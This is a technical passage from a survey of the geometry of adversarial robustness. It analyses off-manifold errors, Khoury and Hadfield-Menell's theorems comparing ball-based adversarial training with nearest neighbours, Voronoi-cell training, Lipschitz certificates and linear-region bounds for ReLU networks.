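Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a more specific account of off-manifold errors in 2021. As Haldar and colleagues summarise it, the boundary first aligns with the data manifold during training, then forms shallow dimples around clusters with different labels, bending just far enough to leave each on the correct side. Every data point therefore ends up close to the boundary in a direction perpendicular to the manifold. Melamed and colleagues report that this account fits experiments on artificial and realistic data, and they present their own theorem as a proven special case of such nearby off-manifold errors.

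The model does not explain errors on the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes this objection to off-manifold explanations in general, citing the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found.

Frozen random weights would not explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. In the PLANES example, if a second classifier's silent weights have their own random signs, the shortest perturbation that fools the first classifier changes the second one's score by only about 0.17, while an error requires a change of 1. The dimpled manifold model has a similar problem unless something makes different networks bend their boundaries in the same direction.

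In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered an alternative explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues describe it, classifiers rely on signals that predict the class well but that people cannot perceive. The shifted version of PLANES is an example. Its 500 small differences distinguish the classes, so two classifiers with the largest ℓ2 margin would use the same differences, and a perturbation that fools one would fool the other. The decisive changes in this example lie almost entirely off the sheets, so the two explanations can overlap.

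### The dimension of what the network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the dimension of the data to the dimension of the inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. For each class, they define a perceptual manifold, which contains every image to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network reaches this confidence. They then estimate an effective dimension from the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

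(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j².

This is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. The researchers argue that each class region therefore fills so much of the input space that every image is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower effective dimension, but even the most robust had one of about 250. In these most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimension looked like animals, while most samples from the other networks looked like noise.

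The correlation is hard to interpret because the sampling method itself links the two quantities. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all directions and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a class region is close to the starting point, the samples remain almost pure noise, so they have a high effective dimension. The 90% confidence threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% confidence on images they classify correctly, but robust ones typically reach only 60–70%, so the threshold excludes most real images from the robust networks' perceptual manifolds.

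A robust classifier must give label i to all of M_i^ε, which has the same dimension as the whole input space, so a class region of full dimension is not in itself a defect. The effective dimension can show whether the region spreads far in every direction or stays concentrated around a thin set.

### Do improbable points matter?

Some recent work discounts points far from the manifold because the data source almost never produces them. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, study data in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. They argue that with so few examples, ordinary adversarial training wastes effort on perturbations that no longer resemble the class. Their method penalises the adversary during training by subtracting from its objective λ times the squared distance to an estimated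 class manifold. They measure this distance in the network's internal features rather than in pixel values.

The paper's second theorem assumes that regions far from the class manifolds have negligible probability. Under this assumption, the robust risk, which is the average of the highest loss within the allowed ball around each input, exceeds the training objective by at most an amount proportional to 1/λ. The abstract includes an essential restriction of this claim to regions where data are dense.

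The linear classifier on PLANES, with silent weights of ±0.1, shows why. Multiplying all its weights by 10 makes its loss on the sheets almost zero. If the features are the inputs themselves, a large λ keeps the training adversary very close to the sheets, where it finds no errors, so the training objective is also close to zero. But an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.05 can cross the boundary from every point, because the boundary is only 0.02 away. The robust risk is therefore high, even though all the probability lies on the sheets and the theorem's assumption holds.

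The low probability of misclassified points, or the small share of volume they fill, is reassuring only if perturbations arise by chance. In the strict manifold model, the data source produces points outside M with probability zero, so ignoring improbable points would mean ignoring every off-manifold adversarial example.

The training method may still be useful. Xian and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on three image collections whose largest class has 100 times as many examples as the smallest. They measured it with standard attacks that are not restricted to the manifold.

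## From the training sample to the whole neighbourhood

Adversarial training looks for errors in the sample neighbourhood X^ε, the union of the balls of radius ε around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition requires a robust classifier to be correct on all of M^ε, which contains X^ε because the training points lie on M.

With a finite training sample and ε below the Federer reach of M, the union X^ε of the ε-balls around the training points never covers all of M^ε. If p is a point of M outside the sample, and q lies at distance ε from p in a direction perpendicular to M, then p is the only point of M within ε of q, so no ball around a training point contains q. Even in codimension 1, a classifier that is right on all of X^ε may therefore have an error within ε of every point of M outside the training sample.

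### The volume bound

Theorem 5 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measures how much of M^ε is left over, in the ℓ2 norm and for ε up to the Federer reach. Write ω_n for the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions and |X| for the number of training points. The balls that make up X^ε may overlap, so

vol X^ε ≤ |X| · ω_d · ε^d.

For M^ε, adding up the (d − k)-dimensional balls perpendicular to M gives

vol M^ε ≥ ω_(d−k) · ε^(d−k) · vol M,

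where vol M is the length of a curve, the area of a surface, and so on. Dividing the two gives

vol X^ε / vol M^ε ≤ (ω_d / ω_(d−k)) · |X| · ε^k / vol M.

Only the ratio of the two ω's depends on the codimension. For fixed k, this ratio shrinks roughly like (2π/d)^(k/2), so X^ε becomes a negligible part of M^ε as the dimension of the surrounding space grows.

For a surface, the ratio is exactly 2π/d. Suppose the training points form a square grid on a flat sheet, just dense enough that every point of the sheet is within ε of one of them. The grid spacing is then √2 · ε, as in the sparsest version of PLANES with ε = 1. Each training point accounts for an area of 2ε², apart from a few extra points along the edges, and the bound becomes

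(2π/d) · ε²/(2ε²) = π/d.

This is 26% in 12 dimensions and 0.6% in 502. The balls cover the whole sheet in both cases, but in 502 dimensions they contain almost none of its neighbourhood.

Theorem 6 reverses the same calculation to give a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to cover the neighbourhood of radius 1 around a flat sheet. For one sheet of PLANES, with area 400, the bound is 400d/(2π). That is 764 balls in 12 dimensions and about 32,000 in 502, whereas 225 are enough to cover the sheet itself. The bound holds even if the balls can be centred anywhere in the space. If the centres have to lie on the sheet, no finite number is enough, for the reason given at the start of this section.

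### Weyl's tube formula and curved surfaces

The lower estimate for vol M^ε is exact for a closed curve such as a circle. For a flat sheet, it is slightly too low because the neighbourhood extends past the edges. For some curved surfaces, it is slightly too high, and in those cases the proof of Theorem 5 has a gap.

Hermann Weyl published the exact volume in 1939. His formula is a sum of terms with increasing powers of ε, and *Convergence of the Reach for a Sequence of Gaussian-Embedded Manifolds* (2015) notes that it holds for radii below the Federer reach and fails beyond it. According to *Variations of Weyl's tube formula* (2021), the first coefficient is the volume of M itself and the next is half the integral of its scalar curvature, a measure of how M bends. *Detecting intrinsic global geometry of an obstacle via the layered scattering* (2021) adds that for a closed surface this second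 coefficient equals 2πχ. Here χ is the Euler characteristic, which is 2 for a sphere and drops by 2 with every hole. For a closed surface of area A, the formula comes to

vol M^ε = ω_(d−2) · ε^(d−2) · (A + 2πχε²/d).

Theorem 5 uses the term with A and drops the other one. This does not overestimate the volume for a sphere, where the dropped term is positive, or for the surface of a ring, where it is zero. For a surface with two holes, like that of a figure-of-eight pretzel, χ is −2, so the dropped term is negative and the true volume is smaller than the estimate.

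The error is small because the Federer reach limits how sharply a surface can bend. This keeps the shortfall below 2/d of the estimate, which is 17% in 12 dimensions and 0.4% in 502. Correcting for it would hardly change the bound, and X^ε would still become negligible in high dimensions.

### Slightly larger balls fill the neighbourhood

The volume bound does not fully support Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that X^ε is a poor model of M^ε and that training on balls is therefore inefficient. Volume is a weak guide to robust accuracy. The bound also compares balls of radius ε with a neighbourhood of the same radius, and a modest increase in the radius of the balls changes the result completely.

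Let the training points be a δ-cover of a flat sheet, so that every point of the sheet is within δ of a training point. Let q be a point at height h ≤ ε straight above a point p of the sheet, in any of the perpendicular directions. Some training point x lies within δ of p. The line from p to q is perpendicular to the line from p to x, so by Pythagoras

‖q − x‖² = h² + ‖p − x‖² ≤ ε² + δ².

Balls of radius √(ε² + δ²) around the training points therefore contain every such q, whatever the codimension. Past the edges of the sheet, the angle at p can be obtuse, so only the weaker bound ε + δ is guaranteed there.

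When ε = δ = 0.5 in 502 dimensions, balls of radius 0.5 cover at most about 0.6% of the neighbourhood, but balls of radius 0.71 cover all of it except possibly the rim beyond the edges. Increasing the radius by 41% multiplies each ball's volume by 2^251, or about 4 × 10⁷⁵, because volume is proportional to the 502nd power of the radius.

Adversarial training can use these larger balls as long as balls around training points of different classes do not overlap. The centres of two such balls are at least 2R apart, so the balls do not overlap if their radius is below R. On a flat sheet, the condition is therefore √(ε² + δ²) < R, which does not depend on the codimension or the vanishing volume share.

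### How dense the sample must be

Theorem 3 applies the same idea to manifolds of any shape and to every norm. It concerns two ways of extending labels from the training points to the rest of the space.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell idealise adversarial training as a ball-based learner, which is any algorithm that gives the correct label inside the ball of radius R around each training point, with no guarantee elsewhere. The nearest neighbour classifier gives every point the label of the closest training point.

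Suppose ε < R and the training sample is a δ-cover of M. Then:

- the ball-based learner is right on all of M^ε if δ ≤ R − ε;
- the nearest neighbour classifier is right on all of M^ε if δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

To prove this, let q be any point within ε of M_i, and let p be a point of M_i at distance at most ε from q. The δ-cover provides a training point x within δ of p. In both cases δ is less than 2R (leaving aside ε = 0), while points of other classes are at least 2R from p, so x belongs to class i. By the triangle inequality,

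‖q − x‖ ≤ ε + δ.

If ε + δ ≤ R, then q is in the ball of radius R around x, and the ball-based learner gives it label i. The nearest neighbour classifier is right if every training point of another class is farther from q than x is. Such a point is at least 2R from p and therefore at least 2R − ε from q, while x is at most ε + δ from q. The classifier is therefore right if ε + δ < 2R − ε, or equivalently δ < 2(R − ε). The inequality must be strict because two training points of different classes may tie for closest when δ = 2(R − ε).

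The nearest neighbour condition is weaker because a point of M^ε can be farther than R from every training point and still have a nearest training point of the right class. Training points of other classes are at least 2R − ε away, which is more than R.

CIRCLES has R = 1, and its widest gap between neighbouring training points should be about 0.14, so δ is about 0.07. The ball-based learner is then right for ε up to 0.93 and the nearest neighbour classifier for ε up to about 0.96, in both 2 and 502 dimensions. This agrees with the nearest neighbour classifier's results in the CIRCLES experiment.

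A related argument gives a lower bound on the distance between the nearest neighbour boundary and M. At a point z on the boundary, the closest training points of two classes are equally far away. Each class manifold is at most δ closer to z than that class's closest training point, so the distances from z to the two manifolds differ by at most δ, whereas they would be equal on the decision axis. The two distances add up to at least 2R, so z is at least R − δ/2 from M, which matches the limit on ε in Theorem 3. In Theorem 12, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make the stronger claim that the boundary approaches the decision axis as the sample gets denser.

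Theorem 11 extends the condition to data with small errors. If the training points lie up to τ away from M, the requirement for nearest neighbours becomes δ ≤ 2(R − ε) − τ. Each unit of noise lowers the guaranteed ε by half a unit. For example, with R = 1 and δ = 0.5, noise of τ = 0.1 lowers ε from 0.75 to 0.70.

The number of training points needed still depends on the dimension k of the manifold, though not on its codimension. To cover a k-dimensional cube of side 20, balls of radius δ = 1 must have a combined k-dimensional volume of at least 20^k. For k = 10, this takes at least 4 × 10¹² training points, and a regular grid takes about 10¹⁵. The theorem is useful only if the class manifolds have very few dimensions or the classes are far apart compared with the size of the manifolds.

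### Flat sheets and the gap in sample size

On two parallel flat sheets at distance 2, Pythagoras replaces the triangle inequality and the conditions become less strict. The closest training point of the right class is at most √(ε² + δ²) from q, leaving aside the rim beyond the edges. The ball-based learner needs this to be at most 1, which gives

ε ≤ √(1 − δ²).

The nearest neighbour classifier needs it to be at most 2 − ε. Squaring both sides gives ε² + δ² ≤ 4 − 4ε + ε², so

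ε ≤ 1 − δ²/4.

The table compares these limits with those of Theorem 3 for the three versions of PLANES.

| Training points | δ | Balls, any shape | Balls, flat sheets | Nearest neighbour, any shape | Nearest neighbour, flat sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With the sparsest grid, the ball-based learner has no guaranteed robustness. The centre of a grid square is exactly 1 from the nearest training points, so even the smallest step off the sheet from there leaves every ball.

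Theorem 4 converts the difference into numbers of training points. For a given ε, nearest neighbours can manage with δ = 2√(1 − ε), while balls need δ = √(1 − ε²). The number of points in the smallest δ-cover of a k-dimensional sheet is roughly proportional to 1/δ^k. Since 1 − ε² = (1 − ε)(1 + ε), balls need more points by a factor of about

(2/√(1 + ε))^k,

which is always more than 2^(k/2) for ε below 1. At ε = 0.75, the factor is 2.3 for a two-dimensional sheet and about 3,900 for a 20-dimensional one. The proportionality is only approximate for sheets of finite size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, accordingly state the gap only up to a constant factor.

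Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe this result as showing that nearest neighbours need exponentially fewer samples than adversarial training. But the nearest neighbour classifier is itself a ball-based learner, so Theorem 4 compares it with the worst member of its own family. If a point q is less than R from a training point x, it is more than R from every training point of another class, because those points are at least 2R from x. The nearest neighbour classifier therefore gives q the same label as x, as the definition of a ball-based learner requires.

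The theorem proves that correctness on the balls doesn't guarantee robustness when the sample is sparse. But it doesn't show that a network trained on those balls will do badly, because the network also classifies the points between the balls, and its answers there can be correct. On PLANES, a network that learns the flat boundary halfway between the sheets is correct everywhere.

### The PLANES experiment

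Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the same kind of network on PLANES as on CIRCLES, but trained it adversarially with ℓ2 perturbations up to 1, which equals R. They started each test attack from the centre of a grid square and again averaged the results over 20 retrainings.

With 450 training points, the attacks still found errors at distances below 1, and they succeeded at smaller distances as the codimension rose. The nearest neighbour classifier made no errors at any ε tested. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 points made the networks more robust, mainly in low codimension, but even with 6,498 points they did not match the nearest neighbour classifier with 450. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) describe the improvement in high codimension as small.

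The theory of the previous paragraphs fits these results poorly. With 450 points, it gives no guarantee for training on balls, yet the networks did fairly well. Their accuracy under attack, averaged over the tested values of ε, was 94% in codimension 10 and 87% in codimension 500. With 6,498 points, a learner that is correct on all the balls would be right for ε up to 0.97 in every codimension. If the networks still had errors well below that distance, those errors were inside the balls of radius 1 around the training points, where training was supposed to remove them. The trouble in high codimension would then come from the training procedure's failure to make the network correct on the balls, not from the share of M^ε that the balls cover.

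An additional experiment in the 2018 paper supports the same conclusion. On a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the trained network's loss had almost no gradient near the data, so projected gradient descent, the attack used in training, stalled close to its starting points. Attacks that follow only the gradient's direction, not its size, still reached the middle between the sheets. A training attack that stalls can miss errors inside the balls.

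The nearest neighbour classifier's perfect score is also partly due to the design of the data. The description suggests that both sheets use the same grid, so that every training point (a, b, 0, …, 0, 0) has a twin (a, b, 0, …, 0, 2) directly opposite. If so, the closest training points to any point q on the two sheets are twins, because twins differ only in the last coordinate. The nearest neighbour boundary is therefore exactly the flat surface x_d = 1. This is true for any grid spacing, and two training points directly opposite each other, one on each sheet, would do as well as 6,498.

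Shifting one grid by half a square removes this advantage. With δ = 1, a point at height h above the centre of a square on the first sheet has squared distance 1 + h² to the corners of the square and (2 − h)² to the training point directly above it. The training point above is closer once h exceeds 0.75, so the classifier starts to fail exactly where the guarantee ends. Nearest neighbours would still work well on these data, though not perfectly.

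### Nearest neighbours on handwritten digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested a nearest neighbour classifier on MNIST, with perturbations limited in the ℓ∞ norm. They generated adversarial examples against an ordinary network and against Mądry and colleagues' robust one, then gave the same images to the nearest neighbour classifier. It was far more accurate than the ordinary network and about as accurate as the robust network up to ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, it still labelled 78% correctly, while the robust network's accuracy fell to 0% under the iterative attack and 39% under the single-step one.

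These attacks targeted the networks, so the 78% is not robust accuracy. No classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5 on MNIST. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an adversary with this budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Any label the classifier gives that grey image is correct for only one digit, which limits robust accuracy to about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. The direct attack on nearest neighbours described earlier fooled that classifier but not the robust network. The two classifiers therefore have different weaknesses, but these results don't establish which is more robust.

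### Training on Voronoi cells

The nearest neighbour classifier divides the space into Voronoi cells. The cell of a training point x contains all points that are at least as close to x as to any other training point. For a dense sample of a low-dimensional manifold, these cells are narrow along the manifold and long in the directions perpendicular to it. They therefore cover M^ε more efficiently than balls, which extend equally far in all directions.

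Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore replaced the ball in adversarial training with the Voronoi cell. The training objective stays the same except for its inner maximum, which is now

max L(θ, x̂, y), the maximum running over all x̂ in the Voronoi cell of x.

Cells of different training points meet only at their boundaries, so unlike overlapping balls, they never assign two labels to the same region. The method also doesn't require choosing a value for ε. Cells extend further where other classes are farther away, so the allowed perturbation adapts to the data.

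Finding the exact worst point in a cell is slow, because every other training point contributes a constraint, so the researchers approximated it. Starting from x, their program takes small steps that increase the loss, and it stops when a step would bring the point closer to a training point of another class than to x. It checks only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes. It ignores those in the same class, because crossing into a neighbouring cell of that class doesn't change the correct label.

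On PLANES with 450 points, this raised the average accuracy under attack from 94% to 99% in codimension 10, and from 87% to 92% in codimension 500. On MNIST, the network was about as accurate as Mądry and colleagues' up to ε = 0.3, the limit they had trained theirs for. Beyond that it was much more accurate, with 76.3% against 2.6% at ε = 0.4.

Part of this difference comes from the training limit of the older network. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained it with a limit of 0.4, its accuracy improved for ε between 0.3 and 0.4 but fell somewhat for smaller ε. Averaged over all tested ε, the scores were 0.67 for the original network, 0.76 for the retrained one and 0.81 for the one trained on Voronoi cells. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored 0.29. The Voronoi network was less accurate on unperturbed photographs but more accurate under larger perturbations.

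All these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one misses. The attacks used here, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, both depend on the gradient, so they are a weak test on MNIST in particular, because of gradient masking. It's also unclear how desirable the higher accuracy at ε = 0.4 is, because Tramèr and colleagues' handmade changes of that size usually altered the digit people saw.

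A network that fits this objective perfectly is right on every Voronoi cell, so it gives each point the label of its closest training point, just as a nearest neighbour classifier does. This would be ideal on PLANES but not on photographs, where the closest training image in pixel distance often belongs to a different class. A network trained this way can therefore be more accurate than nearest neighbours only where it does not fit the objective perfectly.

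### Nearest neighbours as the sample grows

Theorem 3 assumes that the training sample is a δ-cover, but real samples are random. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) asked in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* which classifiers become robust as a random sample grows without limit. They considered methods that label a point by a weighted vote among training points, where the weights depend on where the training points lie.

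Suppose the classes are more than 2r apart, so that robustness at radius r is possible. They prove that the nearest neighbour classifier then approaches 100% robust accuracy at every radius below r as the training sample grows. The same holds for a vote among the k nearest training points, as long as k becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample size. (Here and in the following paragraphs, k is a number of neighbours, not a dimension.) Unlike Theorem 3, this result does not require the data to lie on manifolds, and it allows for rare regions that the sample covers badly. It doesn't give the number of training points needed.

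A classification method can become perfectly accurate as the training sample grows without becoming robust. A histogram classifier cuts the space into cells, splits every cell that contains many training points, and takes a majority vote within each cell. In an example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 on a line and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell between 0.25 and 0.5 never receives a training point, so the classifier gives it a default label, here the second class. Every input from the first class above 0.15 is therefore within 0.1 of points labelled as the second class. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy at that radius stays at 80%, however large the sample becomes.

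In this example the data fill an interval of the line, so the codimension is zero. The errors arise because the algorithm answers arbitrarily where there are no data, as Theorem 4 also allows the ball-based learner to do. On a standard artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, the histogram's robust accuracy settled near 50%, while nearest neighbours' approached 100%.

If the classes overlap or are closer than 2r, no classifier has perfect robust accuracy at radius r. For this case, the 2020 paper analyses adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019. The method removes as few training points as possible to leave points of different classes more than 2r apart, then applies nearest neighbours to the remaining points. With enough data, its robust accuracy at radius r approaches the highest that any classifier can have.

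### Regions that adapt to the data

A single radius for all inputs must be small enough for those closest to the other class, so it is smaller than necessary for inputs farther away. In the earlier example of two diverging line segments, R is only 0.1, but a classifier could be robust to any perturbation of the point (10, 0) up to a size of about 1.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) replaces the ball around an input x with a region V_x, which contains every point closer to x than to any input for which the other label is at least as likely. The paper's ideal classifier has the highest possible accuracy on the data, and elsewhere it gives each point the label of the nearest input. When the class manifolds are separate, this classifier picks the nearest manifold, and its boundary is the decision axis. It assigns the same label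 throughout V_x for every x, so this robustness does not reduce accuracy. No other classifier with the same accuracy can have larger regions around every input, although one can have larger regions around some.

The regions V_x closely match those the Voronoi shortcut searches. The shortcut ignores training points of the same class as x, so the adversary can go anywhere that is closer to x than to any training point of another class. This region is V_x with the training sample in place of the full data source, except that the program checks only a few training points and stops at the first violation.

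If labels are noisy, a vote among the k nearest points in a random training sample approaches the ideal classifier when k grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, while k as a fraction of the sample size shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth in k is not enough in general, although it can be enough for accuracy alone.

Suppose that 10% of the labels in some part of a line are wrong and that k = 9. The probability that a group of nine neighbouring training points has a wrong majority is about 1 in 1,100. Among 10,000 training points there are about 1,100 separate groups of nine, so we expect about one to have a wrong majority. This has a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, but every input whose region V_x includes that group has an adversarial example, and the regions can be large. As the sample grows, k must grow fast enough to make even one bad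 group unlikely.

Histograms fail by this standard too, because some of their empty cells lie inside the regions V_x. Methods that weight each vote by distance succeed if the weights fall off quickly enough. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two such methods on artificial data made of overlapping circles, with 20% of the labels wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. They shrank the regions V_x to several sizes and searched each region for errors on a grid. With exponentially decreasing weights, robust accuracy approached 80% for every size, but more slowly for larger regions. With polynomially decreasing weights, ordinary accuracy also appeared to converge, but robust accuracy did not, and it was worse for larger regions. Each measurement used only 20 test points in each of three trials, so it can confirm the trend but not the exact rates. Real data can't be checked this way, because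 computing V_x requires knowing every input the data source can produce.

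## How smooth and how large the classifier must be

Nearest neighbours and the ball-based learner get their guarantees directly from distances to training points. A neural network instead computes scores from the input with a fixed number of parameters, so whether it can classify every point of M^ε correctly depends on how fast the scores change and how complicated a decision boundary it can form.

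### Smooth scores exist whenever ε is below R

Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier picks the first when a score g(x) is positive and the second when it is negative. The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest L for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A perturbation of size ε then changes the score by at most Lε. Write d(x, M_i) for the distance from x to a class manifold, and consider the score

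g(x) = d(x, M_2) − d(x, M_1).

Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most 1, so L is at most 2. On M_1^ε, the first distance is at least 2R − ε and the second is at most ε, so the score is at least 2(R − ε). On M_2^ε, it is at most −2(R − ε). A smooth, correct score therefore exists whenever ε < R. For CIRCLES in the plane, the score equals 4 − 2r at radius r between the two circles, which is 0.2 at r = 1.9. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant that divides g by the sum of the two distances. This variant equals 1 on the first class and −1 on the second, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/R.

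Conversely, suppose a score g with Lipschitz constant L has margin m, meaning that g is at least m on all of M_1 and at most −m on all of M_2. A point within ε of M_1 then has a score of at least m − Lε, and a point within ε of M_2 has a score of at most −m + Lε. The classifier is therefore correct on M^ε for every ε below m/L. This ratio cannot exceed R, because the closest points of the two classes are 2R apart and the score must change by at least 2m between them.

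The linear classifier on PLANES with 500 silent weights of ±0.1 has a margin of m = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of L = √6, so m/L ≈ 0.41, which is the exact distance from the data to the decision boundary. The score is constant on each sheet, so the Lipschitz constant comes entirely from directions that lead off the sheets. Measuring how smoothly the score varies along the data would not have revealed the problem.

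For nonlinear scores, m/L can greatly underestimate robustness. For example, if one class is at −1 on a line, the other is at 1, and the score is 10x clipped to [−1, 1], then the boundary is at 0, one unit from both classes, but m/L is only 0.1. The score x gives the same classifier and has m/L = 1. In general, the signed distance to the boundary is a score with L at most 1 and a margin equal to the classifier's true robustness. Every robust classifier therefore has some smooth score, but a trained network may compute a different one.

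### Certificates at single test points

A certificate for an input x is a proof that no perturbation below a certain radius changes the classifier's answer. In the simplest certificate, this radius is the size of the score at x divided by L, the score's Lipschitz constant. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a related lower bound for a single input from its margin and the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's internal features. More, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Order Matter* that tight Lipschitz constants for whole networks are hard to compute, and much work relies on bounds and approximations.

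Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives an upper bound on L, but the bound can be loose. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, which gives a bound of 2.

Even an exact certificate covers only the ball around its own test point. To cover M^ε, every point of M must be close to a certified one. If the test points form a δ-cover, with δ below 2R so that each point of M has a nearby test point of its own class, and each has a margin of at least m, the guarantee holds for

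ε < m/L − δ.

For other kinds of certificates, the smallest certified radius replaces m/L. On CIRCLES, with δ ≈ 0.07 and the best possible ratio m/L = 1, this gives 0.93, the same as for the ball-based learner.

Image test sets are too small to be δ-covers with a useful δ unless M has very few dimensions. Certificates on random test points still give a reliable estimate of the vulnerable share. If all 10,000 certificates in a test succeed at radius ε, the vulnerable share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, though M^ε may still contain errors.

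### Counting the flat pieces of a boundary

A ReLU network builds its scores from units of the form max(0, w·x + b). Wherever the same units are active, the score is linear, so the network divides the input space into linear regions. Within each region, the decision boundary is at most one flat piece (apart from degenerate cases that a tiny change to the network removes).

In the plane, the boundary for CIRCLES is then a chain of straight segments between radii 1 + ε and 3 − ε. The longest possible segment touches the inner limit at its midpoint and the outer limit at both ends. From the centre, it covers an angle of 2·arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)). The segments must go all the way round, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell obtain a minimum of

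π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)).

| ε | Inner limit | Outer limit | Segments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 23 |

Regular polygons with these numbers of sides fit between the limits, so the counts are exact. As ε approaches R = 1, the number of segments grows like 2.2/√(1 − ε), so reducing the gap 1 − ε to a quarter of its size doubles the number.

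These numbers are small for a network. The 100 hidden units in the CIRCLES experiment can divide the plane into up to 5,051 regions. Adding dimensions to the space does not raise the numbers, because a prism with the same polygon as its cross-section separates the neighbourhoods in any codimension.

### Theorem 7: an exponential bound for spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 7 replaces the circles with two concentric spheres of radii r_1 < r_2 that have codimension 1 in d dimensions. Let τ = R − ε be the slack. A boundary that is right on M^ε must lie between radii r_1 + R − τ and r_1 + R + τ. The proof compares two areas:

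- The boundary encloses the ball of radius r_1 + R − τ, so its area is at least that of the ball's surface.
- By Pythagoras, each flat piece fits inside a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius √((r_1 + R + τ)² − (r_1 + R − τ)²) = √(4τ(r_1 + R)).

Dividing the first area by the second gives a lower bound on the number N of linear regions:

N ≥ 2√π · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) · [(r_1 + R − τ)² / (4τ(r_1 + R))]^((d−1)/2).

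Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The factor in front of the bracket grows only like √(2πd). The printed proof drops τ from the inner radius and so has r_1 + R instead of r_1 + R − τ. With radii 1 and 3, ε = 0.9 and d = 100, the corrected bound is about 6 × 10³³ regions, while the printed one is about 10³⁶. Both bounds grow exponentially with d.

For these radii, the bracket exceeds 1 only if ε is above about 0.66, so the theorem is uninformative for smaller ε. A different count shows that the number of regions is exponential there too. With ε = 0, a flat piece between radii 1 and 3 covers only directions within arccos(1/3) ≈ 71° of a single direction, which is at most (8/9)^(d/2) of all directions, a small share in high dimensions. A classifier that is right on the two spheres therefore needs at least (9/8)^(d/2) flat pieces even without robustness. This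 is 361 in 100 dimensions and about 10²⁰ in 784. Robustness makes the exponential growth faster, but the growth comes from covering a curved surface of many dimensions with flat pieces. The circles are one-dimensional, so their counts do not depend on d.

### Many regions from few parameters

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take Theorem 7 as proof that robustness can require larger models, but the theorem bounds the number of linear regions, which can far exceed the number of parameters. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so h units allow up to 2^h combinations. The bound of 6 × 10³³ regions therefore implies only that a network needs at least 113 units.

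A deep network can in fact separate the spheres cheaply by approximating the squared norm ‖x‖². The method is known from the work of Yarotsky, whose results on approximation by deep ReLU networks Li and colleagues build on. It starts with the tent function

T(z) = 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying T repeatedly doubles the number of tents each time, at a cost of two units per step. For z between 0 and 1, the sum

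z − T(z)/4 − T(T(z))/16 − …

approaches z² from above. After s tent terms, the error is at most 1/4^(s+1).

For the spheres of radius 1 and 3 with ε = 0.9, every coordinate in M^ε is between −4 and 4. The network applies the approximation to |x_i|/4 and multiplies the result by 16. With five tent terms per coordinate, the total error in 100 dimensions is at most 100 × 16/4⁶ ≈ 0.39. The estimate of ‖x‖² is at most 1.9² + 0.39 = 4.00 near the inner sphere and at least 2.1² = 4.41 near the outer one, so a threshold of 4.2 classifies all of M^ε correctly.

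This takes about 1,600 units and 4,100 nonzero weights, although the resulting boundary has more than 10³³ flat pieces. Halving the slack τ adds at most one tent term per coordinate. Therefore, Theorem 7 rules out networks with few linear regions, but not small deep networks.

### Data that force a network to be large

Li and colleagues bound the number of parameters itself. Their main lower bound uses a grid of K^(d−1) positions on the flat surface x_d = ½. At each position they place one data point, slightly above the surface for the first class and slightly below it for the second. Using this surface as the decision boundary classifies all the data correctly, but every point is extremely close to it.

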